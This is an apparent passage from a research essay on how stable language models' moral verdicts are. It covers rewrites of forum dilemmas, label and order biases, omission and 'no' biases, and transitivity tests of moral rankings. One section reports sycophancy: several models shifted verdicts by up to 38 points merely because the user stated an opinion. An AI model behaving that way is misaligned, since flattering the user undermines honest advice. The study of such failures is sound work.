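The small edits deleted a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark that the weather was unusually warm. After these edits, 7.5% of verdicts changed, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude is mostly within the noise floor. However, the noise floor counts a post if its three original verdicts were not all the same, while the 7.5% counts a post if one new verdict differed from the most common of those three.

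To compare them directly, suppose a model departs from its usual verdict with probability e. Three verdicts then fail to match with probability 3e(1 − e). Setting this equal to the average noise floor of 8.3% gives e ≈ 2.9%, so only about 3% of single verdicts would have changed without any edit. The figure could be as high as 5.5% if the models were evenly split on some posts and perfectly consistent on the rest. Either way, the small edits probably did change a few verdicts in every hundred. These changes went about equally in all directions, so the edits added noise rather than bias. Some of the deleted sentences may also have been relevant to the verdict, such as one that gave the narrator's height and weight in a post about body image.

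Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts. One rewrite told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other changed 21.3%. It kept the first person and mainly removed the forum's language, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

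Most of the "viewpoint" effect therefore appeared even when the narrator was still telling the story. Both rewrites also changed the answer labels, for example from "YTA" ("You're the Asshole") to "At_Fault". These labels don't mean quite the same thing, since somebody can be at fault for a scratched car without having behaved badly. O'Hara and colleagues found a similar difference between "wrong" and "blameworthy" in people. Because the viewpoint, the forum language and the labels changed together, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the viewpoint.

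### Whether the narrator should matter

Even if viewpoint alone changes a model's verdict, the change may not be an error. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a rewrite can subtly alter how responsible a character seems or what the character appears to intend. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and thought all preserved the main conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19.

A first-person account also comes from someone with an interest in the verdict. If a man writes that he calmly asked his girlfriend not to drink so much coffee, a reader might suspect that he was less calm than he says. If a neutral narrator says that he was calm, the reader has less reason to doubt it and could reasonably blame the man less.

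Across the experiment's two viewpoint rewrites, 1,852 verdicts changed from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 changed from blaming to clearing. The models may have been more lenient when the person they were judging seemed to be the one asking. However, random changes would also have gone more often towards blame than away from it, because most of the original verdicts cleared the narrator.

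A better test is to have each party describe the same conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a model on such cases, and the model sided with the narrator in both versions 45.3% of the time. At least one verdict in each of those pairs was wrong, unless both people were blameless. Caution about biased testimony can't explain this result, because it would make the model side with narrators less often.

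### Persuasion and the user's opinion

The persuasion rewrites added a sentence about the narrator's attitude, other people's opinions or somebody's past behaviour. Overall they changed 10.8% of verdicts. Sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" produced the largest shift, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

Claiming innocence tended to make the models blame the writer more. In one post, a man had tried to nudge his anxious girlfriend away from caffeinated tea, and three of the four models initially blamed no one. The rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models then blamed him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious.

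Neither response is clearly a mistake. The friends may know things about the argument that the post leaves out, and a man may be more likely to have been overbearing if he doesn't wonder whether he was. The admission "This isn't the first time" adds a fact about the narrator's behaviour. The 10.8% therefore includes both sensible responses to new evidence and possible performance errors.

The user's opinion can have a much larger effect, even on recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (October 2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, on 240 first-person moral stories. In one type of message, the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently. In another, the user hesitantly disputed the model's answer without proposing a different one.

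| Model | Shift after a stated opinion | Shift after a hesitant dispute |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Sonnet 4.6 looked the steadiest of the four models in the tests of stated opinions, but Sonnet 5 did in the tests of disputes. Changing a verdict because the user stated an opinion is harder to defend than responding to the friends' reaction, because a bare opinion adds no fact about the case.

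### The format of the question

An elicitation protocol is the format a researcher uses to ask for a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, but tried three other protocols on a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts. In one, they asked for the explanation first. In another, they moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to instruct a model. In the third, they gave the model the post without any instructions.

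On the original posts in the sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Across the whole sample, verdicts from the three formats with instructions matched one another 67.6% of the time. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. Each figure comes from 100 posts, so the margin of error for GPT-4.1 is about ten percentage points, but the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

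Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the post. This is hard to judge because they measured the two effects on different samples. In the full set, 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The protocol sample contained equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, so it had a much larger share of posts whose verdicts tend to change. On an ordinary mix of posts, the protocol would probably have changed fewer verdicts.

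Removing the instructions had the largest effect. Without them, models blamed only the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% under the usual protocol, and 21% of replies contained no verdict. Many offered sympathy and practical advice instead. A model that appears harsh in a benchmark may therefore be much more lenient with someone who describes an argument and asks for help.

Some of the 55% of verdicts that changed probably reflect classification errors, because another language model had to sort the free replies into the five categories. It agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a validation sample, while the raters agreed with each other on 68%. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in blame is more reliable than the overall rate of change.

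Free replies can be much clearer than this. In Huang's July 2026 experiment, models also answered moral dilemmas in their own words, but they were told to decide. They committed to a course of action in 97.5% of replies, and their decisions closely matched the ratings they gave the two courses separately (median correlation 0.87). Two other models classified the replies and agreed on 99.3% of them. A choice between two acts, as in Huang's dilemmas, is easier to classify than a division of blame. Still, the contrast suggests an open format can work well if models are told to decide.

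### Option labels and positions

Oh and Demberg found that a model's preference for an answer label can look like a preference for some kinds of people. They re-examined a study in which Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) gave Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMa2-7B-chat. Takemoto concluded that most of these models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

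Takemoto's dilemmas were unbalanced. Choosing "Case 1" meant favouring the larger group in about three quarters of the relevant dilemmas, and favouring pets, old people, men, fit people and people of high status in similar proportions. After Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed preferences on several features, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto found.

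Oh and Demberg then changed the prompts for four smaller, openly available models. They swapped only the labels, swapped only the descriptions, and made several changes to punctuation and phrasing. As a control, they gave the models easy cases in which one option killed people and the other spared everyone.

| Model | Choices changed by swapping labels | Choices changed by swapping descriptions | Same choice in all 16 prompts | Correct in easy cases |
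|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 65% | 52% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10% | 78% | 0.01% | 88% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 39% | 43% | 1.3% | 94% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 37% | 19% | 12.6% | 99% |

The easy-case figures come from prompts that used the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", LLaMa2-7B-chat scored 51%, no better than guessing. Adding the instruction "Never ever start your response with 'I'", which was meant to prevent refusals, also changed 87% of its choices in the dilemmas.

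Mistral's results fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg describe. Mistral usually chose the same description when only the labels were swapped, and usually chose the other description when the descriptions swapped places.

LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct handled the easy cases almost perfectly but answered the dilemmas inconsistently. Oh and Demberg infer that such models can follow the task but can't reason reliably about competing values. Another explanation is that the model had no preference between many of the pairs, so an option's label or position decided its answer. The model was fairly consistent when the two groups differed only in species or number, but much less so when they differed only in gender. Having no settled preference for saving women over men, or the reverse, is arguably the right attitude, but a forced choice can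 make it look like confusion.

The 16 prompts are also a demanding test, and at a temperature of 0.6 some choices would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated exactly. More recent work reports smaller effects. Before any extra training, the model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas when the order of the options was reversed.

### Preferring inaction and answering "no"

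Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) make the most direct comparison between models and people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave the same dilemmas to people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, in three studies with 285, 474 and 491 human participants. The cases included assisted suicide, whistleblowing, saving water in a drought and everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

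People often judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, a tendency known as *omission bias*. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did. One example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* is a question about somebody who hates a job that helps a lot of people. On questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

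Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. To measure this, Cheung and colleagues asked about both an act and its opposite, so a consistent respondent who said no to one would say yes to the other. People's answers differed between the two forms by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The two biases are easy to confuse because answering "no" often also means doing nothing. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in October on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer. In the first question, you decide whether to tell the friend to kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop them. If you answer "no" to both, the deer stays alive in the first version and dies in the second.

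Gemma-3-12B answered "no" to both questions in 55% of pairs, compared with 6.3% for Gemini-2.0-flash. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones in all three families Lee and colleagues compared. In the Llama 3.1 family, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. Lee and colleagues count every double "no" as omission bias, but inaction is always the "no" answer in their design, so a model that simply preferred the word "no" would get the same score. They also chose dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random selection.

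Huang's experiment can separate a model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" from its moral verdict, using dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials. On Huang's scale, where −1 means always "no" and +1 always "yes", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards the word "yes" instead.

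GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no overall bias towards "yes" or "no", but seemed to favour approving verdicts by 0.42 once Huang replaced those words with neutral letters. This effect appeared when Huang reversed the question by changing only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite act, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, which may be no effect at all.

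Cheung and colleagues investigated the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version trained only to predict text showed neither, nor did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that later training produced the biases in Llama 3.1, but the chatbot version had several kinds of training, and the comparison doesn't identify which was responsible. A text-predicting model that answered almost at random would also show little bias, so we would need to know how decisively each version answered to rule that out. The evidence also covers only one family of models.

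### Reasoning before the answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether a model's verdict depends less on the format of the question when the model writes out its reasoning first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats with instructions on 69.2% of posts when it reasoned and 67.8% when it did not. The figure was 61.3% for DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3, and 58.6% for V3. The difference was much larger between OpenAI's o3-mini (78.4%) and GPT-4.1 (58.9%), but they are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

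The models were less consistent on posts where they checked their own reasoning. When they checked it in all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never checked it. Different models tended to check their reasoning on the same posts, which suggests that difficult posts caused both the checking and the disagreement.

Huang found that reasoning reduced bias more in newer models, but only for some biases. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason at length moved its score from −0.91 to about −0.21. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting almost eliminated the preference for a position but left the preference for a word. Claude Opus 5 showed little bias of any kind at its highest setting, but this may partly reflect the choice of dilemmas, because the model was so decisive that few of them were close enough for a bias to change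 its answer.

Models don't always reason when asked to. At a low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning in 96.5% of Huang's trials. An experiment comparing that setting with no reasoning would therefore mostly compare responses produced without reasoning in both conditions.

A model's verdict also depends on how it reasons. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, models answered "no" to both questions less often when they reasoned step by step or first stated a general moral principle. They gave this double "no" more often when they had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. Perhaps they chose inaction at first and rarely changed their answer after arguing against it. The first two methods made answers more consistent overall, but they also produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the drop in double "no" answers was a shift from one inconsistency to another.

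### Comparing people and models

Some of these disturbances affect both people and models, but few experiments allow a fair comparison of their size.

| Disturbance | People | Models | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | 14% of ratings reversed after a week | Mixed verdicts on 4 to 13% of posts in three runs | Both vary, but the sizes are not comparable |
| Preference for inaction | Present | Stronger in the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested | Larger in those models |
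| Preference for "no" | 4.6-point gap between opposite questions | Gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points | Much larger in those models, but newer models vary |
| Viewpoint | Large effect of "you" against "John" in one experiment, none in another | 21 to 27% of verdicts changed | Too many differences in design |
| Labels and positions of options | No matching test on these dilemmas | Up to 78% of choices changed after a swap | Large in small models, with no human figure to set beside it |
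| Order of cases | Usually affects the less clear case | These experiments judged cases separately | No comparison |

Noise is especially hard to compare between people and models. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants had a week to forget or reconsider their answers, and used a seven-point scale. The models chose among five verdicts and had no memory of their previous runs. Researchers can also change how much a model's answers vary by adjusting its temperature, which they can't do with a person.

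Most framing experiments with people measure only the net difference between two groups, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva count every changed verdict. A 24% flip rate in models is therefore not necessarily a bigger effect than a 20-point gap between groups of people.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same wording, options and rating scales that people had received in earlier studies. It acknowledges that a model may still favour an option because of its position or label, which could be mistaken for a difference in values between models and people.

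Cheung and colleagues avoid most of these problems by giving people and models matched pairs of questions and measuring the same gap in both. But their human figure averages hundreds of people, whose leanings towards "yes" or "no" may cancel out, while each model is a single respondent. The models were more biased than people were on average, but a particular human adviser could be as biased as any of them.

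## How to test for a stable ordering beneath noisy choices

When a person or model gives varying moral verdicts, researchers can test whether the answers reflect one consistent ranking of acts from most to least wrong. If they do, we can treat the ranking as the respondent's competence and attribute the answers that depart from it to performance.

To look for a ranking, researchers ask which act is worse in every possible pair from a set. The answers fit a ranking only if they are *transitive*, meaning that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z. Suppose that in x a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture, in y a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon, and in z an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. If someone thinks the cat worse than the shortcut, the shortcut worse than the joke, and the joke worse than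 the cat, no ranking fits all three answers.

If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, that single circle is weak evidence against a stable ordering, because one of the three answers may have been a slip. Researchers therefore need a model of how someone with consistent views could give varying answers.

### Three models of choice

Let p(x,y) be the probability that a respondent judges x worse than y. Three models place different limits on these probabilities.

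| Model | What it requires | Why answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | Some ranking exists such that p(x,y) ≥ 0.5 whenever x ranks above y | The respondent has one ranking and makes errors, perhaps many |
| High certainty model | The same, with p(x,y) ≥ 0.9 | The respondent has one ranking and rarely makes errors |
| Mixture model (general random utility model) | p(x,y) is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y | The respondent has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions, without errors |

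The mixture model implies that, for every three acts taken in any order,

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose a respondent ranks x above y on 90% of occasions and y above z on 90%. Each fails on 10% of occasions, so both must hold on at least 80%. Whenever both hold, x ranks above z, so p(x,z) must be at least 0.8. With five acts or fewer, any probabilities that meet this condition for every triple fit some mixture of rankings. With more acts, they must meet further conditions.

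The same choices can fail the weak utility model but satisfy the mixture condition. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student whose adviser chooses where on campus they meet. The adviser prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. No single ranking fits these choices, so they fail the weak utility model. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest place, so she has a sensible ranking for each day. The mixture condition holds, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

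Another student's adviser favours the first place over the second with probability 0.9, the second over the third with probability 0.9, and the first over the third with probability 0.7. A single ranking with some errors could produce these choices, but no mixture of rankings could, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. Regenwetter and his co-authors used the example to argue that many reported violations of transitivity are not violations. When they reanalysed data from studies of people and animals, the mixture condition failed only about as often as chance would predict.

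Passing can also be weak evidence of a stable ordering. A respondent who tosses a fair coin for every pair chooses each act with probability 0.5, which satisfies both the weak utility model and the mixture model. Only the high certainty model requires the respondent to favour one act over another.

### What five language models' choices looked like

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested language models for transitivity on non-moral choices. Wasson and colleagues, an overlapping team, then applied the three models to the moral choices mentioned earlier, in which five language models chose which of two wrongs was worse.

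The wrongs came from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into a small number of basic concerns. Wasson and colleagues used seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. They made six blocks of decreasing severity, each with one violation of every principle, which gave 21 pairs per block. Each model judged every block twice, with the order within each pair reversed the second time. That produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

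The first three columns of figures give the number of sets, out of 12, that fitted each model of choice. The last column gives the number of pairs, out of 21, whose ranking reversed between the two presentation orders of the same block. It uses the rankings that Wasson and colleagues list, and covers only blocks that fitted a single ranking in both presentation orders.

| Language model | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture | Pairs reversed |
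|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 to 2 (5 blocks) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 to 3 (4 blocks) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 18 and 20 (2 blocks) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 17 and 20 (2 blocks) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 (1 block) |
| **All sets** | **36 of 60** | **8 of 60** | **13 of 60** | |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the sets had only weak or unstable orderings, but 36 of the 60 passed, which is far more than chance would produce. There are 2,097,152 ways to pick the worse act in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking, so about one set in 416 would pass if each choice leaned one way or the other at random. The sets that failed were also mostly close to a ranking. In 15 of the 24, only one of the 35 possible triples formed a circle, compared with an average of nearly nine for random choices. Some of these circles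 may have come from near-ties, since probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 are enough to make a set fail.

The low mixture score of 13 out of 60 is harder to interpret because the mixture model allows no errors. For example, choice probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 clearly indicate a ranking, but they fail the mixture test because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, which exceeds the limit of 1. At least three of the eight sets that passed the high certainty test failed the mixture test. The low score is therefore evidence against error-free switching between rankings, but not against switching combined with occasional errors.

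The more serious problem is presentation order. Wasson and colleagues compared the two versions of each block and found that the ranking, or the triples that violated it, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. The changes varied in size. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek usually moved a principle or two by one place, while the other three models nearly reversed their rankings. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from first place to sixth.

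When swapping the presentation order reverses a ranking almost completely, the model must have favoured the same number, 1 or 2, in nearly every pair, regardless of which violation had that number. Yet these sets of choices passed the weak utility test in both orders. One of Grok's sets passed all three tests, although it ranked 20 of the 21 pairs the opposite way from the same block in the other order. A set of choices can therefore be perfectly transitive and still depend almost entirely on the layout of the question.

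The gap between the two groups of models is suspiciously clean, with at most 3 reversed pairs in one and at least 17 in the other. The cause might be a strong preference for a position, or an error in recording which violation had which number in the reversed prompts for three of the models. Wasson and colleagues have published the raw probabilities, which should make this easy to check.

All these choices came from the first token of each answer, with reasoning switched off. Wasson and colleagues also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide token probabilities. They leave open whether deliberation would make the choices more orderly, but there is some reason to expect it would. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study by Tak and colleagues in which language models often violated the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, but followed them substantially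 better when they used more reasoning. The 60 sets therefore describe models' immediate leanings in early 2026, and the same models might have been more consistent after reasoning.

### How averaging can create an ordering

Most evaluations of models' values average over many questions before looking for a ranking. The averaging can produce a ranking that none of the original sets of answers had.

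| | p(x,y) | p(y,z) | p(x,z) | Favoured answers | p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | x worse than y, y worse than z, z worse than x | 1.6 |
| Set 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | y worse than x, z worse than y, x worse than z | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | x worse than y, y worse than z, x worse than z | 0.75 |

Both sets are cyclic, so neither fits a single ranking. Both also break the mixture condition. Set 1 does so directly, because 1.6 is greater than 1. Set 2 does so when we take the acts in the opposite order: p(z,y) + p(y,x) − p(z,x) = 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. (Checking both directions is the same as requiring the figure in the last column to lie between 0 and 1.)

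The average passes both tests. It fits the ranking x > y > z, but it also fits a mixture in which the respondent uses x > y > z 55% of the time, z > y > x 25% of the time, and y > z > x and z > x > y 10% of the time each. The cycles in the two sets of choices ran in opposite directions and cancelled out when averaged, so anyone who saw only the average would think the respondent had an ordering that appears in neither set.

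If two sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, so does their average. An averaged result therefore passes the mixture test whenever all the sets behind it do, and sometimes when none of them do. But averaging can either create or remove a fit to a single ranking. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for choosing x over y, y over z and x over z fit the ranking x, y, z, and probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same choices fit y, z, x, but their average of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 is cyclic.

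Wasson and colleagues found the same artefact in their own data. Gemini failed the mixture test in all 12 of its sets but passed it when the sets were averaged. After averaging each model's 12 sets, they found that four of the five models passed both the mixture test and the weak utility test. Those four seemed to share one moral hierarchy, since all of them put physical care first and loyalty last and differed little in between.

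GPT-5.2's average ranking is exactly the one it gave in its fourth block, in both presentation orders, so Wasson and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the averaged rankings matched no individual set. That average is a fair summary of something the model did, whereas the averages for Gemini and Grok combine rankings that were nearly opposite.

### People's moral choices

Wasson and colleagues modelled their experiment on *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), a study of people by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues. That study tested the choices of 28 people against the same three models. Every person's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model and the mixture model, while the model with a tight limit on errors did poorly. A statistical comparison favoured the mixture model, in which people have uncertain but transitive preferences.

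All 28 people fit a mixture, compared with 13 of 60 sets from the language models, but the test for the language models was stricter. Researchers have to estimate people's probabilities, so they reject a model of choice only if the data depart from it by more than sampling error would explain. With the language models, even a tiny departure counted as a failure.

Wasson and colleagues point out that the human study also pooled answers across different cases. Its results are therefore more comparable with the language models' averages, four out of five of which passed. Some of the 28 people might have failed if researchers had been able to test each block of cases separately, as they could with the models.

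The results for people fit the kidney experiments, where participants were consistent on easy comparisons and wavered on close ones. If people's choices reflect rankings at all, they do so loosely. The human study doesn't settle whether this is because people make errors around one ranking or because their ranking changes, since every participant's choices were consistent with both models.

### One noisy ordering or several

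*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found more support for mixtures of orderings in language models. They gave seven openly available models every pair from a list of 50 Moral Machine characters and asked which person should be sacrificed. The models also compared jokes, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

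Some of the moral choices were cyclic. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain such results. If each character has a score and all scores are subject to the same kind of noise, choices should be easier when the scores are further apart. So if x ranks above y and y above z, p(x,z) should be at least as high as both p(x,y) and p(y,z). In nearly all cases, the models' choices broke this rule much more than noise would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. But the rule assumes that all characters are equally hard to judge. If one character's score is noisier than the others', a respondent with a single ranking can break the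 rule too.

They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. The model assumes that, for each choice, the respondent draws one of the rankings, answers at random with some probability, and otherwise tends to choose the character with the higher score in that ranking. It predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with some of the largest improvements on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for those dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to need almost five. The second figure is doubtful because, in tests on artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five.

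This doesn't contradict Wasson and colleagues' result. They asked whether a mixture without errors could reproduce a set of choices exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues allowed errors and asked which description predicted the choices better.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles a parliament, because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values. The results for city populations are a problem for this interpretation. OLMo 3 7B seemed to need nearly five rankings for them, about twice as many as for the moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third-largest of the listed cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Nobody would attribute that difference to competing values. Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion, but interpret the several rankings of moral cases as plural values. They may be right, but the method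 gives the same kind of output for confusion as for plural values, and they acknowledge having no independent check on what the rankings represent.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

Values can be hard to tell from confusion even without mixtures. Suppose a respondent says that x is worse than y 90% of the time. Under the weak utility model, the respondent believes that x is worse and makes errors 10% of the time. But a respondent who believed that y is worse and made errors 90% of the time would give the same answers. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that errors are in the minority, which is sensible but isn't supported by the answers themselves.

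Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They divide an agent into two parts. The *reward function*, R, says how much the agent values each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including the agent's skill, biases and carelessness. Together they produce the agent's *policy*, π, which specifies what it does in every situation:

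p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so more data can't help. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because any of them can be paired with a planner that produces that policy regardless of reward.

For example, suppose a member of the kidney committee chooses the younger patient in the morning and the first name on the list late in the afternoon. All of these explanations fit everything she does:

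| What she values | How she turns her values into choices |
|---|---|
| Giving kidneys to younger patients | Well in the morning, but badly when she is tired |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that happen to produce these choices |
| Making exactly the choice she makes in each situation | Perfectly |
| Avoiding exactly the choice she makes in each situation | As badly as possible |
| Giving kidneys to older patients | By reversing her values, then choosing as in the first row |

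Most people would pick the first explanation, and scientists faced with several theories that fit the data often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't pick it out. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can specify it, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits lets us work out the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour.
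2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into the second, third or fourth explanation. These are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. The first explanation has to specify more, such as how much tiredness affects her and in which cases. It is probably more complex.
4. The fifth explanation only puts a minus sign in front of both parts of the first, so the two are about equally simple.

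The argument assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that a reasonable explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour. They also show that simplicity still doesn't identify the reasonable explanation when a program's running time is taken into account.

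Nobody seriously thinks the committee member is trying to avoid everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge one another's values and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people must share *normative assumptions* that observation alone can't supply. These are beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The result is therefore less alarming where everyone shares the assumptions, but it still matters in disputed cases, such as whether people's reluctance to push the man off the footbridge expresses a value or a bias.

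### Assumptions that would break the tie

Researchers already make several normative assumptions. One is that certain features of a question, such as the numbering of the options, should not affect the answer.

Another assumption is that people judge better when they are rested, informed and unhurried. The test for performance errors described earlier depends on it. If the committee member stops choosing the first name after a night's sleep, we learn that tiredness caused those choices. We still need the assumption to conclude that her rested choices, rather than her tired ones, express her values.

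We could also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. This helps when their answers are steady, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Another approach is to look at how the agent reaches its decision. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want to win money, and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

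If Alice were a short computer program, we could read the code to tell whether she was trying to win or lose. Code that estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls when the chance is above a half, would show that she was trying to win. She would be trying to lose if the code estimated that chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below a half. This works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" represent those things, and a brain has no such labels. Researchers can inspect a language model more easily than a brain, but they still have to interpret what its parts represent.

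### Consistent orderings that are not moral

Even under the usual assumptions, a model could give the same ranking every time, whatever the order of the options, for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. A model that always picked the longer of two descriptions would be perfectly transitive and would pass all three tests. Wasson and colleagues therefore describe transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of moral competence they mean, the ability to weigh values against one another.

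Even a ranking that follows the moral content may not be a ranking of principles. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, people had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations in every block, so a model that responded only to severity would tend to put physical care above loyalty. Five of the six physical-care violations also involve cruelty to animals, such as throwing rocks at cows, so the apparent priority of physical care might partly be a concern for animals.

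Sanctity is a clearer example. GPT-5.2 ranked the sanctity violation first in the block where a woman has sex with a recently dead loved one, and last or next to last in the block where a gay man offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink. This looks inconsistent as a ranking of principles, but it is easy to defend as a judgement of two very different acts.

Researchers who want to know whether a ranking depends on moral considerations have to change one of them and see whether the ranking moves in the right direction. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports a similar test with people, who judged 21 versions of a war dilemma about how many civilians to sacrifice to save soldiers, then judged them again after a change in who was willing to take part. If people respond to consent for moral reasons, they should accept at least as many civilian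 deaths as before when the civilians are willing, and no more than before when only the soldiers are. A respondent who ranked the options by the length of their descriptions would have no reason to follow that pattern.

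## What a language model's moral verdicts are evidence of

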